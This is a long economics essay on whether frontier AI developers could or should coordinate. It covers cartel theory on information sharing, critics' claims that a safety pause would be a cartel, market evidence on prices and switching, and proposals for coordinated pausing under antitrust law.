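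The ban also does nothing where firms can collude without talking, and where they do talk, it depends on authorities finding out. Gerlach, in *Stochastic Market Sharing, Partial Communication and Collusion*, studied firms that each have an imperfect private forecast of demand. They could do as well by talking only when demand was strong, and letting the market pass between them at random over time when it was weak, as by talking all the time. An authority that examined a few months of weak demand might therefore find no communication.

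For AI developers, the second half of Kühn's test is the difficult part. A private message giving the launch date and price of an unreleased model fails it easily, since customers gain nothing from the message. Test results showing that the same model can help someone build a weapon may also reveal how capable it is, but banning developers from sharing them could do a great deal of harm. Kühn's rule is attractive because the communication it prohibits is worth little to anyone except a cartel, and that isn't true of these test results.

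### Reports nobody can check, and totals that name nobody

In *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed that exchanging sales reports can help firms collude even if a firm that gives secret discounts can also lie about its sales. Their argument depends on the fact that firms charging the same price tend to have good and bad months together, and that a secret price cut breaks this pattern.

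Suppose two firms each have high sales in half of all months and low sales in the rest. While both charge the agreed price, their sales are both high or both low in 95% of months. If one secretly cuts its price, the other has low sales in 55% of months, and the cheat can no longer tell from its own sales which months those are. Without reports, the honest firm would need years to tell 55% from 50%.

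Now suppose both firms report "high" or "low" at the same moment each month, and start a price war with some probability if the reports differ. A firm that isn't cheating does best to tell the truth, because its own sales are a very good predictor of the other firm's report. The reports then differ in only 5% of months. If one firm cheats, the best it can do is report "low" every month, and the reports still differ 45% of the time. Cheating therefore raises the risk of a price war ninefold, even though neither firm can verify the other's reports.

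In David Spector's model, as the OECD explains it, reliable sales figures arrive late, but firms also share early reports that nobody can check at the time. These reports let firms notice when one of them has taken too much of the market, and that firm can then give some of it back without a price war. The reports in effect shorten the time it takes to detect cheating, so a cheat has less time to profit.

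The result on industry totals in *Information Exchange in Cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) holds even though a total doesn't reveal who cheated. Suppose four firms normally sell 100 units each, and one sells only 80 this month. If the industry total has fallen from 400 to 320, demand was weak, but if it is still 400, somebody has taken the firm's customers. The firm doesn't need to know who, because a general price war punishes the cheat along with everyone else.

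This weakens Kühn's rule where it was most permissive, since firms that want totals to forecast demand can also use them to police each other. But totals are less useful to a cartel when each firm's sales fluctuate for reasons unrelated to its rivals, because a firm's share of the total is then weak evidence of cheating.

The OECD also cites a 2022 model by Harrington in which firms that privately share their planned prices end up charging customers more, even without monitoring each other or retaliating. Prices rise because the exchange changes what firms expect from their rivals. Such an exchange does harm even where the market is too unstable for a cartel.

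### When members know too much

Some cartels have gone to great trouble to keep members from seeing one another's figures, which suggests that more data doesn't always help a cartel. The members of a European cartel in isostatic graphite passed a calculator round the table, and each secretly added its own sales so that they could see only the total. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes this and similar cases in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene, where the members gave their figures to an intermediary who returned only aggregates. These companies were already plainly breaking the law, so a wish to comply with it can't easily explain why they hid their figures from each other.

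Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that information also lets cartel members see when cheating would be most profitable. For example, two sellers might each bring a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park every day. If neither knows the weather, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each has the market to itself about half the time. If a forecaster tells them it will be sunny, both bring ice cream and split the customers at a lower price.

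Cartels that divide up the market face the same problem. Members of the choline chloride cartel, for example, agreed that the European companies would leave North America and the North American companies would leave Europe. A company in such a cartel doesn't need its rivals' sales figures to set its own prices at home, and it will soon notice if a rival starts selling there. The figures can only help it decide when to enter the rival's territory.

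Suppose two firms collude by staying out of each other's home markets. In each market, demand each season is equally likely to be strong or weak, giving the firm that serves it a profit of 150 or 50. If one firm invades the other's market, it takes that season's profit there, but the arrangement then collapses and neither firm earns anything in later seasons. A firm that doesn't know the level of demand in its rival's market expects to gain 100 by invading. It would lose an average of 100 in every later season, worth 100 × δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor, so it keeps to the arrangement if δ is at least 0.5. If the rival shares early figures showing strong demand, the gain from invading is 150, and δ has to be at least 0.6. Two firms with a δ of 0.55 could therefore collude only if they didn't share their figures.

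This doesn't overturn the older theory, which Sugaya and Wolitzky trace partly to a 1992 result by Michihiro Kandori. Kandori considered firms that all see the same public data and act only on that data. More precise data can't hurt a cartel in that case, because its members can always agree to act as if the data were vaguer. But they can't agree to forget what one of them has learned privately, so private information can hurt a cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky also showed in separate work that full transparency is best for a cartel in some standard models, including repeated Cournot competition with linear demand.

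Which effect is stronger therefore depends on how the cartel works. Members that sell to the same customers need data to catch secret discounts, while those that stay out of each other's territory can catch an invader without it. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples with both effects, the best amount of information for the cartel rises with the firms' patience. It falls the longer demand conditions last, because old figures then better predict when cheating would be profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that their evidence from real cartels is suggestive at best, because the statistical link between divided markets and coarse data is positive but weak.

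A bidding ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori gained by hiding the designated winner's bid from its other members, according to *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021). A member thinking of cheating didn't know how low it had to bid to win, so it risked breaking with the ring and still losing the contract.

Sharing information could either help or hinder collusion among AI developers. If they were competing for the same large contracts and wanted to stop, shared sales figures would help them. But if each had settled into its own part of the market, detailed figures would mostly show which part was worth entering. Similarly, if developers were all delaying releases, one that knew its rivals were a year from a comparable model would also know how much it could earn by releasing early.

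### The critics who see a cartel in AI

In 2026 the argument moved from trade statistics to AI. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" suggests a worry that the exemption would keep new competitors out. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had tried to put such an exemption into law.

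In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow makes the most detailed case that the slowdown would be a cartel. The economic argument begins with switching costs, which are what a customer has to spend or give up to change supplier. These are close to zero for chatbots. Makers of AI gadgets told Doctorow at a trade fair that they could change models with a click if their supplier raised its prices. A developer that spends billions on a model therefore can't stop investing and collect the profits, because a rival will soon have a better model and the customers will leave. Doctorow calls this a "Red Queen's Race", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place, and thinks only a pact not to compete could end it.

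As evidence, Doctorow says that "all of OpenAI's best customers" moved to Claude almost overnight after a major update by Anthropic. In an edited version two days later, *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) wrote "scores of" instead of "all". The weaker claim is enough for the argument, which requires only that customers can leave easily.

Low switching costs explain why developers might want a pact better than they explain how developers could keep one. If customers leave at once for a slightly better offer, as in the Bertrand model, the temptation to cheat is strongest. The pact would also have to cover investment in new models, which is harder to observe than price. Developers would need to know how much computing power their rivals were using and how capable those rivals' unreleased models were. Developers who sincerely wanted to pause for safety would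 need the same information, so a request for it can't show whether the motive is safety or collusion.

Doctorow argues that antitrust law forbids a pact and that a pact would cede the market to Chinese models that customers can download and run themselves. Doctorow puts these models only four months behind the American ones. If they kept up their pace, an American pause of more than four months would let them overtake. Doctorow concludes that the American developers need the government to exempt them from antitrust law and ban the Chinese models. The economic reasoning is sound, because a cartel that leaves out a close competitor can't raise prices much. But someone who wanted a pause purely for safety would also want to include the Chinese developers, since a pause gives little protection from models built outside it.

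A broad enough exemption could also make a pact easier to run. Stigler observed that the most efficient ways to stop secret price cuts are to fix each firm's market share or assign each buyer to one seller, and that antitrust law rules these out mostly because they are easy to detect. Members of legal cartels have often fixed market shares and inspected each other's output. If AI developers were allowed to set limits on training and inspect each other's compliance, they would have similar tools for restricting investment, whatever their intentions.

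The claims about motive need separate evidence. Doctorow argues that fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) gives the companies a reason to ask for permission to stop competing, and that they have wanted to stop for years. Doctorow's examples are Jedi Blue, an advertising deal between Google and Facebook; Google's payments to Apple, which Doctorow calls a bribe to stay out of search; and an agreement among large technology companies not to recruit each other's engineers. The recruitment agreement is well documented. Jedi Blue is a weaker example, because in 2022 an American judge dismissed the claim that it was an illegal conspiracy. None of the three involved OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are better evidence about Google and Meta than about the companies whose warnings Doctorow distrusts most.

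In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". A bad motive would be a good reason to distrust what the companies say about the risks, but it wouldn't be evidence of how a slowdown would affect prices. Even developers who sincerely feared the risks could agree to a pause that let them charge more for the models already on sale. Hanley and Rao would still let the companies discuss safety, and they propose a structure for those talks to use until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

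## The view that AI developers compete too hard to collude

Other observers doubt that the developers could keep a pact even if Congress allowed one. Hoffman (2026) makes this case in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, whose title refers to the oil exporters' group that limits its members' output. Hoffman argues that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wants no part of such a group, and that cutthroat competition seems "hard-coded" into technology executives.

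The economist Cowen (2026) develops the second reason in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, drawing on Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*. The book describes the rivalry between Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. None of them trusts the others with very powerful AI, and each sincerely believes the world would be better off if his own company built it first. Cowen thinks they also sincerely care about safety but worry even more about losing the race.

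Rivalry of this kind would make collusion harder. In the basic model, each firm cares only about its own profit. If each of four founders instead counted every dollar the average rival earned as a loss of 50 cents, sharing the market equally would be worth half as much to each founder. Cheating would be worth as much as before, because the rivals earn nothing while it lasts. With a monthly discount factor δ of 0.98, the longest detection lag at which collusion could last would fall from 14 months to six. If the founders counted each dollar the average rival earned as a full dollar lost, they would gain nothing by sharing the market and no cartel could last.

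But these founders are racing to build powerful AI, not to sell it cheaply. High prices would help fund the race, so a founder who badly wanted to win might still be glad to avoid competing on price. Whether the developers could keep prices high depends more on the market than on the founders' personalities.

### A few leaders and many followers

Three companies receive most of what businesses spend on access to language models. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI's share had been 50% in 2023. Three firms are few enough for collusion to be plausible, but shares that change this fast make it hard for them to agree on how to divide the market.

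The most detailed data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studies sales through APIs, the interfaces through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Customers pay by the token (a word or piece of a word). The paper's main source is OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one interface. It uses OpenRouter's prices from July 2023 to December 2025 and its usage figures for 2025, and checks many of the results against records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

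They compared closed models, which customers can use only on terms set by the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| On OpenRouter | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers by December 2025 | 10 | 75 |
| Models listed since 2023 | 217 | 434 |
| Share of tokens | More than 70% | Less than 30% |
| Chance of a price change in a given week | 1.8% | 5.5% |
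| The same, weighted by use | 0.9% | 10.5% |

The number of closed developers stayed at ten from April 2025, while the number of open-weight developers kept growing. Demirer and colleagues suggest that new closed developers now face diminishing returns. Training a frontier model takes so much data, computing power and expertise that few companies can try.

However, OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Many are start-ups, and nearly half of recent use was for programming. *AI Premium*, a later study of the same marketplace, estimates that OpenRouter accounts for about 2% of the world's monthly token use. The data also exclude people who use chatbots directly.

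### Prices that fall without being cut

Developers of closed models rarely change a published price. The 0.9% weekly chance in the table, which is weighted by use, amounts to roughly one change every two years. Most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale, and a new version often costs about the same as the old one. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices.

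The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of 2023's state-of-the-art performance had fallen by a factor of about 1,000. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, the cost of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell by around 90% in 16 months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark.

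The price of a given level of quality can fall this fast without cuts to the prices of existing models, because developers keep releasing better models at the old price and cheaper models that match the old quality. Customers mostly spend the savings on better models, so the average price they pay per token has stayed about the same.

The price of a given level of capability has fallen a thousandfold, which a cartel that controlled that price is unlikely to have allowed. List prices have been stable, which can be a sign of collusion because cartel members may avoid changing prices for fear of starting a price war. It is harder to rule out that developers avoid undercutting each other on their newest models, where customers have the fewest alternatives. List prices change so rarely that there is little evidence for or against price matching.

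Price competition is stronger among companies that sell access to open-weight models. The number of companies running models for customers on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because of newcomers hosting open-weight models. For some of these models, more than 20 companies offer the same one, so they compete on price, speed and reliability. At the same measured level of intelligence, an open-weight model costs about 90% less than a closed one.

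That gap suggests that closed developers charge well above the cost of running their models, unless their models are much more expensive to run. They also have to recover the cost of training, so even a large profit on each token needn't mean collusion.

### Customers who can leave but mostly stay

Doctorow argued that customers can change models with a click. On Azure, the share of businesses using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those using several still sent over 90% of their work to a single model, so they seem to have been experimenting with the others.

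Customers are also slow to react to price. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model and measured how use changed when one company changed its price from day to day. Their preferred estimates put the price elasticity just above one, so a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. If the elasticity is 1.1, a company that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens but earns only about 1% more revenue. Its profit probably falls, because it has to process the extra tokens.

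In the Bertrand model, the same price cut would win every customer. Over a few days, a firm therefore gains much less from undercutting a rival than the standard calculation assumes. This makes collusion easier to sustain but also less necessary. Taken literally, an elasticity of 1.1 means a firm would profit most by charging 11 times its running cost, even without colluding. Demand probably responds more over several months, when customers have time to test an alternative, so these figures are not a guide to long-run prices.

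Customers seem to respond faster to new models. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that use of a new model rises quickly and levels off within weeks. But many of its users may come from the same developer's older models. Demirer and colleagues report that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly took business from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models. Use of Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without immediate switching from other models.

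No model leads in every kind of work. Programmers mostly use models near the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play choose much less capable ones. A cartel of frontier developers would therefore have the most power over programmers and others who need the best model. The developers already have partly separate customers, so they compete less with each other and each has less to gain from undercutting the others.

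### Why innovation weakens collusion

A colluding firm refrains from cheating to protect its future profits from collusion, but those profits are worth less if a competitor's better model may drive the firm out of the market first.

Let s be the chance that a developer keeps its competitive position from one month to the next. A unit of profit next month is then worth δ × s today, because the developer receives that profit only if it keeps its position. A unit two months ahead is worth (δ × s)², and so on. In the condition for collusion, δ × s therefore replaces δ as the discount factor.

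If δ is 0.98 and s is 0.97, the product is about 0.95, which cuts the longest lag that four firms can tolerate from 14 months to five.

The lead in AI changes hands often. GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each led Demirer and colleagues' measure of intelligence for about a year, but since April 2024 the lead has changed more often, mostly through small improvements. The most used model on OpenRouter usually keeps its place for only a few months. The ten models that were most used at the end of 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier.

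Suppose a developer had a 25% chance each month of losing the lead, and losing it permanently ended the developer's profits. The adjusted discount factor would be 0.98 × 0.75, or 0.735. At that value, four firms couldn't collude even if they noticed every price cut within a month.

This view exaggerates the risk of falling behind, because a developer whose model falls behind usually has another one coming. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point during 2025, and none went out of business after losing it.

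Collusion is much easier to sustain when developers that fall behind can catch up. Suppose each developer has a 3% chance each month of falling too far behind to earn anything, and then a 20% chance each month of catching up, so that it spends an average of five months out of the market. Suppose also that a developer that cheats takes the whole market, except while it has fallen behind, until its rivals notice, and that nobody earns anything after that. Under these assumptions, four firms can sustain collusion even if cheating goes unnoticed for 13 months, almost as long as if they were never displaced. Rapid innovation therefore weakens collusion mainly when it brings in new developers or drives old ones out permanently, and much less when the same few companies keep overtaking one another.

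Innovation can still break up a cartel when a firm knows it is about to fall behind. If four firms share the monopoly profit equally, a firm that expects to be overtaken in four months has less than one month's total monopoly profit left to collect. It would earn more by undercutting the others now, even if they noticed after a month. A developer about to release a far better model may also cheat, because a price war would hurt it less. Sharing information about unreleased models could therefore destabilize a cartel as well as help it, because members would learn which of them will soon have little reason to cooperate.

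### Growth and scarce computing power

Growth in demand has the opposite effect, because it makes future profits larger. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), US firms reported spending $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase of about 50%. From this, the Atlanta Fed made a rough estimate of $280 billion in total spending for 2026. In Excess Returns' *Azeem Azhar on Where AI Value Will Accrue*, the analyst Azeem Azhar gives a much lower estimate of $110 billion for generative AI outside China in the year to June 2026. The two figures measure different things, and the market's size is less certain than its rapid growth.

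If each developer's profits also grew by 50% a year, or about 3.4% a month, the adjusted discount factor would rise from 0.95 to 0.983. The longest tolerable lag would rise from five months to 17, more than offsetting the effect of a 3% monthly risk of permanent displacement. But profits may not grow as fast as spending, and growth attracts new competitors. Growth can also make cheating harder to detect, since a developer that loses customers to a secret discount may still see its sales rise.

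A developer whose data centres are full can't serve many of its rivals' customers, so it gains little by undercutting those rivals on price. It also can't threaten them with much of a price war.

In the earlier example with four firms, the price was 20 under Bertrand competition and 70 under monopoly. If each firm can supply only 15 units, the price falls no lower than 60, because buyers want all 60 units at that price. Each firm earns 600 without colluding, compared with 625 under a perfect cartel.

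A firm that cheats on the cartel can sell its full 15 units at just under 70, earning about 750 for one period, and then loses only 25 in each later period. Firms need a discount factor of at least 0.83 to deter cheating, compared with 0.75 when capacity is unlimited. The capacity shortage makes collusion harder to sustain, but firms would also gain little from it because prices are already close to the monopoly level.

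The shortage lasts only if nobody builds more. If each firm expands to 20 units, the price falls to 40 and each earns 400. A group that wanted to keep prices high would therefore try hardest to limit construction, so Cowen is right to pay attention to spending on computing power. Cowen calls it "the real variable to watch" and says the race to invest is intensifying despite talk of a pause.

This is good evidence that the developers aren't colluding to limit investment, but it can't rule out collusion on price. Firms that tacitly agree not to compete on price may still race to build capacity, hoping to get a larger share of the profits. AI developers also need computing power to train new models, so they might keep building even if they had stopped competing for current customers.

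### The rivals who stay outside

In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg did not join them. *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026) reports that he accepts independent testing of models but doesn't want the whole industry to follow one pace and one set of rules. He believes that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to make AI safe. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that plaintiffs are now using this argument in court against four of Meta's rivals.

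A firm outside a cartel can make the cartel pointless. Suppose the four firms in the example compete on quantity and three of them collude. When the three cut output to raise the price, the fourth produces more.

The three now behave like one firm facing a single rival. They make 33⅓ units between them, the outsider makes the same number, and the price rises from 40 to 53. The outsider's profit rises from 400 to 1,111. The three colluding firms also earn 1,111 in total, or 370 each, which is less than the 400 each earned before colluding.

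Colluding firms fare better when they sell different products and compete on price. Suppose each of four firms has no costs and sells 60 units, minus its own price, plus a fifth of the sum of its rivals' prices. If three of them set their prices together, each one's profit rises from 1,837 to 2,011. The fourth firm raises its price too, and its profit rises even more, to 2,244, so each firm would rather be the one outside the agreement.

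AI developers' day-to-day pricing is probably closer to the second example, and their decisions about data centres are probably closer to the first. Meta's refusal would therefore hinder a pact on capacity more than one on price. How much it would hinder either also depends on whether Meta can make models good enough to attract the other companies' customers.

Musk and Jensen Huang have doubts too, like Zuckerberg. 정 writes that Musk supports slower development but distrusts a joint supervisory body through which the large companies could lead rule-making. Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is wary of a uniform slowdown. Nvidia sells more chips when developers build more data centres, so it would lose from a pact to build fewer.

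Huang and Zuckerberg also want open-weight models to remain available. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes their fear that a small group of gatekeepers would otherwise control AI, while Amodei and others who favour pacing worry more about dangerous capabilities spreading. Both men also have commercial reasons for their position, since Meta is building a business around open AI tools and buys large numbers of Nvidia's chips.

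Open-weight models limit what a cartel can charge even if their makers join it. A company can't take back a model it has released, so others can keep running it. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team have released many of these models, including more than 50 from Qwen by mid-2025.

If customers in the four-firm example can get an open-weight model for 10 and think a frontier model is worth 30 more, a cartel of frontier developers cannot charge them more than 40. The four firms would charge 40 under ordinary Cournot competition anyway, so a pact to raise prices would gain them nothing.

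Open-weight models do less to limit prices for customers who need the best model. The Toulouse economists expect cheap open-weight models to attract low-value users while high-value users stay with premium ones. In their model, a closed developer does best by cutting prices for the users in between. This fits usage on OpenRouter, where open-weight models never reached 30% of tokens despite being about 90% cheaper, and where their share had been falling since August 2025. A cartel could still overcharge customers for whom the cheap models aren't good enough.

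### What softens competition anyway

Fierce rivalry between the founders hasn't stopped their companies from cooperating. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The three companies were already sharing information about attempts to copy their models. This cooperation is evidence against the idea that their leaders are temperamentally unable to work together. It is little evidence about whether they could collude on price, because neither effort required any of the companies to lose sales to the others.

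AI developers can also see one another's list prices. OpenRouter takes prices directly from the companies that run the models, so a rival could learn of a price cut within minutes. The detection lag then lasts only until the rival responds.

Innovation does little to prevent collusion when firms respond quickly to a rival's price cut. With a δ of 0.98 and a lag of one month, four firms could collude even if each had a 23% chance every month of permanently losing its position. If they responded within a week, they could still collude with a monthly risk of about 70%. The argument from innovation is therefore much stronger for secret discounts, which rivals may take months to discover, than for published prices.

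OpenRouter also publishes how many tokens customers use on each model. For sales through OpenRouter, developers therefore have something close to the shared sales figures that Stigler thought a cartel would want. A developer could notice within days that a rival was gaining customers without any visible price cut. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of global AI use, and large companies can negotiate contracts elsewhere.

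Cloud companies that sell other developers' models can see how much customers use them. The Azure data that Demirer and colleagues used record each business customer's daily use of each model. Microsoft, which owns Azure, develops its own models and also sells models from OpenAI, xAI and, more recently, Anthropic. Google likewise sells Anthropic's models alongside its own through its cloud service. Unless Microsoft and Google keep these records from the people who price their own models, they can track competitors' sales without the developers exchanging any information.

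Shared investors could also weaken competition. Amazon, for example, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, whose models it sells. A company that owns part of a rival gets back some of the profit it loses when customers switch to that rival, so it has less reason to compete for them.

A single stake in a rival may have little effect on prices. In the four-firm Cournot example, if one firm owned 15% of another and took that share of its profits into account, the price would rise only from 40 to 40.6. But if common investors led all four firms to give each other's profits a weight of 15%, the price would rise to 46.6, without any threats or monitoring. Whether investors influence pricing in this way is disputed, and a minority shareholder may have no say in pricing.

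Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that these ties are most likely an efficient division of labour, in which large technology companies supply money and computing power and developers specialize in building models. This arrangement may also have increased the number of competitors, because Anthropic might not have been able to afford frontier models without such partners. But a partnership that keeps a developer in the market can also make it compete less fiercely with its backer.

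The number of competitors could still fall. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an industry crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. With an adjusted discount factor of 0.95, going from four equal firms to three would raise the longest tolerable lag from five months to seven.

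## The view that some coordinated restraint would be good

Buyers normally lose when rivals compete less, but if the product harms people who neither buy nor sell it, those people may gain. Some researchers think advanced AI could harm outsiders so much that its developers should coordinate to hold back.

When a developer spends three extra months testing a model, it alone loses sales and perhaps its lead. But everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower chance of a serious accident or attack. Each developer therefore tests less than they would all choose if they decided together.

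### Why developers race

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes cutting corners on safety to release sooner as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but it benefits buyers, whereas cutting corners on safety harms the public as well as the companies.

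Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 6 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 13 and the careful one earns 2. Whatever the other does, each earns more by rushing, so both rush and earn 6. Trust alone doesn't help, because even a developer sure that its rival will be careful earns more by rushing. But if fines or lost customers cut what a lone rusher earns from 13 to 8, a developer does better to be careful when it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If being careful alone also earned 5 instead of 2, that threshold would fall to one-third.

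Askell and colleagues list five conditions for cooperation: developers trust each other, gain a lot if all of them are careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by rushing alone, and do badly if everyone rushes. Sharing information mainly builds trust, since a developer that can see its rivals' testing has less reason to fear that they are skipping it.

Developers can also punish each other, because the race goes on for years. With the original payoffs and a discount factor δ of 0.98 a month, the threat of a permanent return to rushing would keep both careful as long as neither could rush unnoticed for more than 41 months. Tacit collusion on price works the same way. But the threat doesn't work if a developer that rushes can win the race before anyone reacts. Askell and colleagues expect less cooperation if progress is very fast, because the race would then be closer to a game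 that companies play only once.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models racing as driven by the commercial prize for being first and by each lab counting only its own share of a danger to all of them. In its main example, with three labs, removing the prize closes over 90% of the gap between racing and full coordination. If the labs already count the whole danger, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. A rule that binds all the labs reduces the risk much more than restraint by a single lab.

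Developers might not always need an agreement to restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms that care only about profit both pause when their models are slightly too capable for the available safety methods. They race when their models are far beyond that point, so this restraint fails when the danger is greatest.

### Agreements to stop

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. In *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examine this "Assist Clause" as one of fourteen forms of cooperation and describe it as essentially a promise by one company not to compete with another.

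To limit the harm to competition, they suggest that the assisting company move its researchers to safety work instead of shutting down its AI development. They also want enough companies to join to calm the race, and enough to stay out to keep the market competitive. These aims conflict because the companies that stay out can keep racing.

Hua and Belfield also discuss a "Windfall Clause", under which companies promise to redistribute profits above a set threshold. This would make winning the AI race less valuable without limiting what anyone sells, so it would pose less risk to buyers.

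Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which Felstead summarises. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn that somebody has found a model with dangerous capabilities. They also stop developing and deploying similar models and publishing related research.
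4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capabilities and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the developers pause.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
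| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers to hire an outside evaluator, report failures and pause | High, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tests every developer's models and tells all of them when one fails | In between |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None |

The third step changes a developer's reasons for testing. A developer that has to stop alone when it finds a danger falls behind its rivals, so it has a reason not to look very hard. That reason is weaker if everyone has to stop. But a general pause also protects whoever is ahead when it starts, and a leader that expected rivals to catch up might welcome one for that reason alone.

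Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a pause has to be collective and that each developer must be able to verify that the others have stopped. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked all labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the labs' lack of confidence that the others would follow. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI also says that a slowdown must be collective: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

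A pause would be more likely to hold if developers committed to it, reported failures, checked on each other and punished cheating. A cartel needs the same features, and Felstead points out that they would help a court establish that the developers had made an anticompetitive agreement. Felstead supports only a narrow mechanism for safety, with conditions to stop developers from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

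Even an honest pause would cost buyers something. If prices would otherwise fall as fast as the price of matching GPT-4 did, a six-month pause that stopped the fall would leave buyers paying about 2.4 times as much for the same capability as they would have without it. The cost would be lower if the pause covered only the most capable models and cheaper ones kept improving.

### When a cartel does better than competition

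Even an ordinary cartel can do some good if its product is harmful enough. Suppose four Cournot firms have no costs, the price is 12 − Q when they sell Q units in total, and each unit does harm h to outsiders. Each firm sells 2.4 units, for a total of 9.6, at a price of 2.40. Consumers' surplus is 9.6²/2 = 46.08 and the firms' combined profit is 23.04. A cartel would sell 6 units at a price of 6, which would reduce consumers' surplus to 18 and raise combined profit to 36.

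Adding up everyone's gains and subtracting the harm gives

competition: 46.08 + 23.04 − 9.6h = 69.12 − 9.6h

cartel: 18 + 36 − 6h = 54 − 6h

The cartel is better if 3.6h exceeds 15.12, that is, if h exceeds 4.2. The best quantity is 12 − h, where the value of the last unit to its buyer equals the harm it does.

If h is 5, the cartel spares outsiders 18 units of harm and earns its members an extra 12.96, while buyers lose 28.08. The total rises by 2.88, but buyers bear the whole loss and the firms receive a large part of the gains. Somebody who cared only about buyers would oppose the cartel however high h was, unless the harm also fell on buyers.

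One firm can do little by itself. If it stops selling, the other three raise their combined sales from 7.2 units to 9, so total sales fall only from 9.6 to 9. With h at 5, harm to outsiders falls by 3, while the firm loses its whole profit of 5.76.

The example is a poor guide to AI in one important way, because it ties harm to the number of units sold, while the gravest risks from AI depend more on how developers build their models and how fast they make them more capable. A cartel that doubled the price of existing models would reduce their use and probably some misuse. But its members could still train their next models just as fast, and would have more money to do it.

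Even where harm depends on sales, a cartel chooses its output to maximise profit, so this one sells 6 units whether h is 1 or 11. That is the best quantity only if h is 6. If h is 1, the cartel sells far too little, and if h is 11, it sells six times the best quantity.

### When firms plan a public benefit together

Competition authorities have considered similar arguments about the environment. In 1999 the European Commission let makers of washing machines agree to stop selling inefficient models while still competing on price. The Dutch authority objected to an agreement among energy companies to close five coal plants with about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. It concluded that electricity prices would rise and that other polluters would use the plants' carbon permits. A pause by some AI developers could fail in a similar way if it freed chips and researchers for the others.

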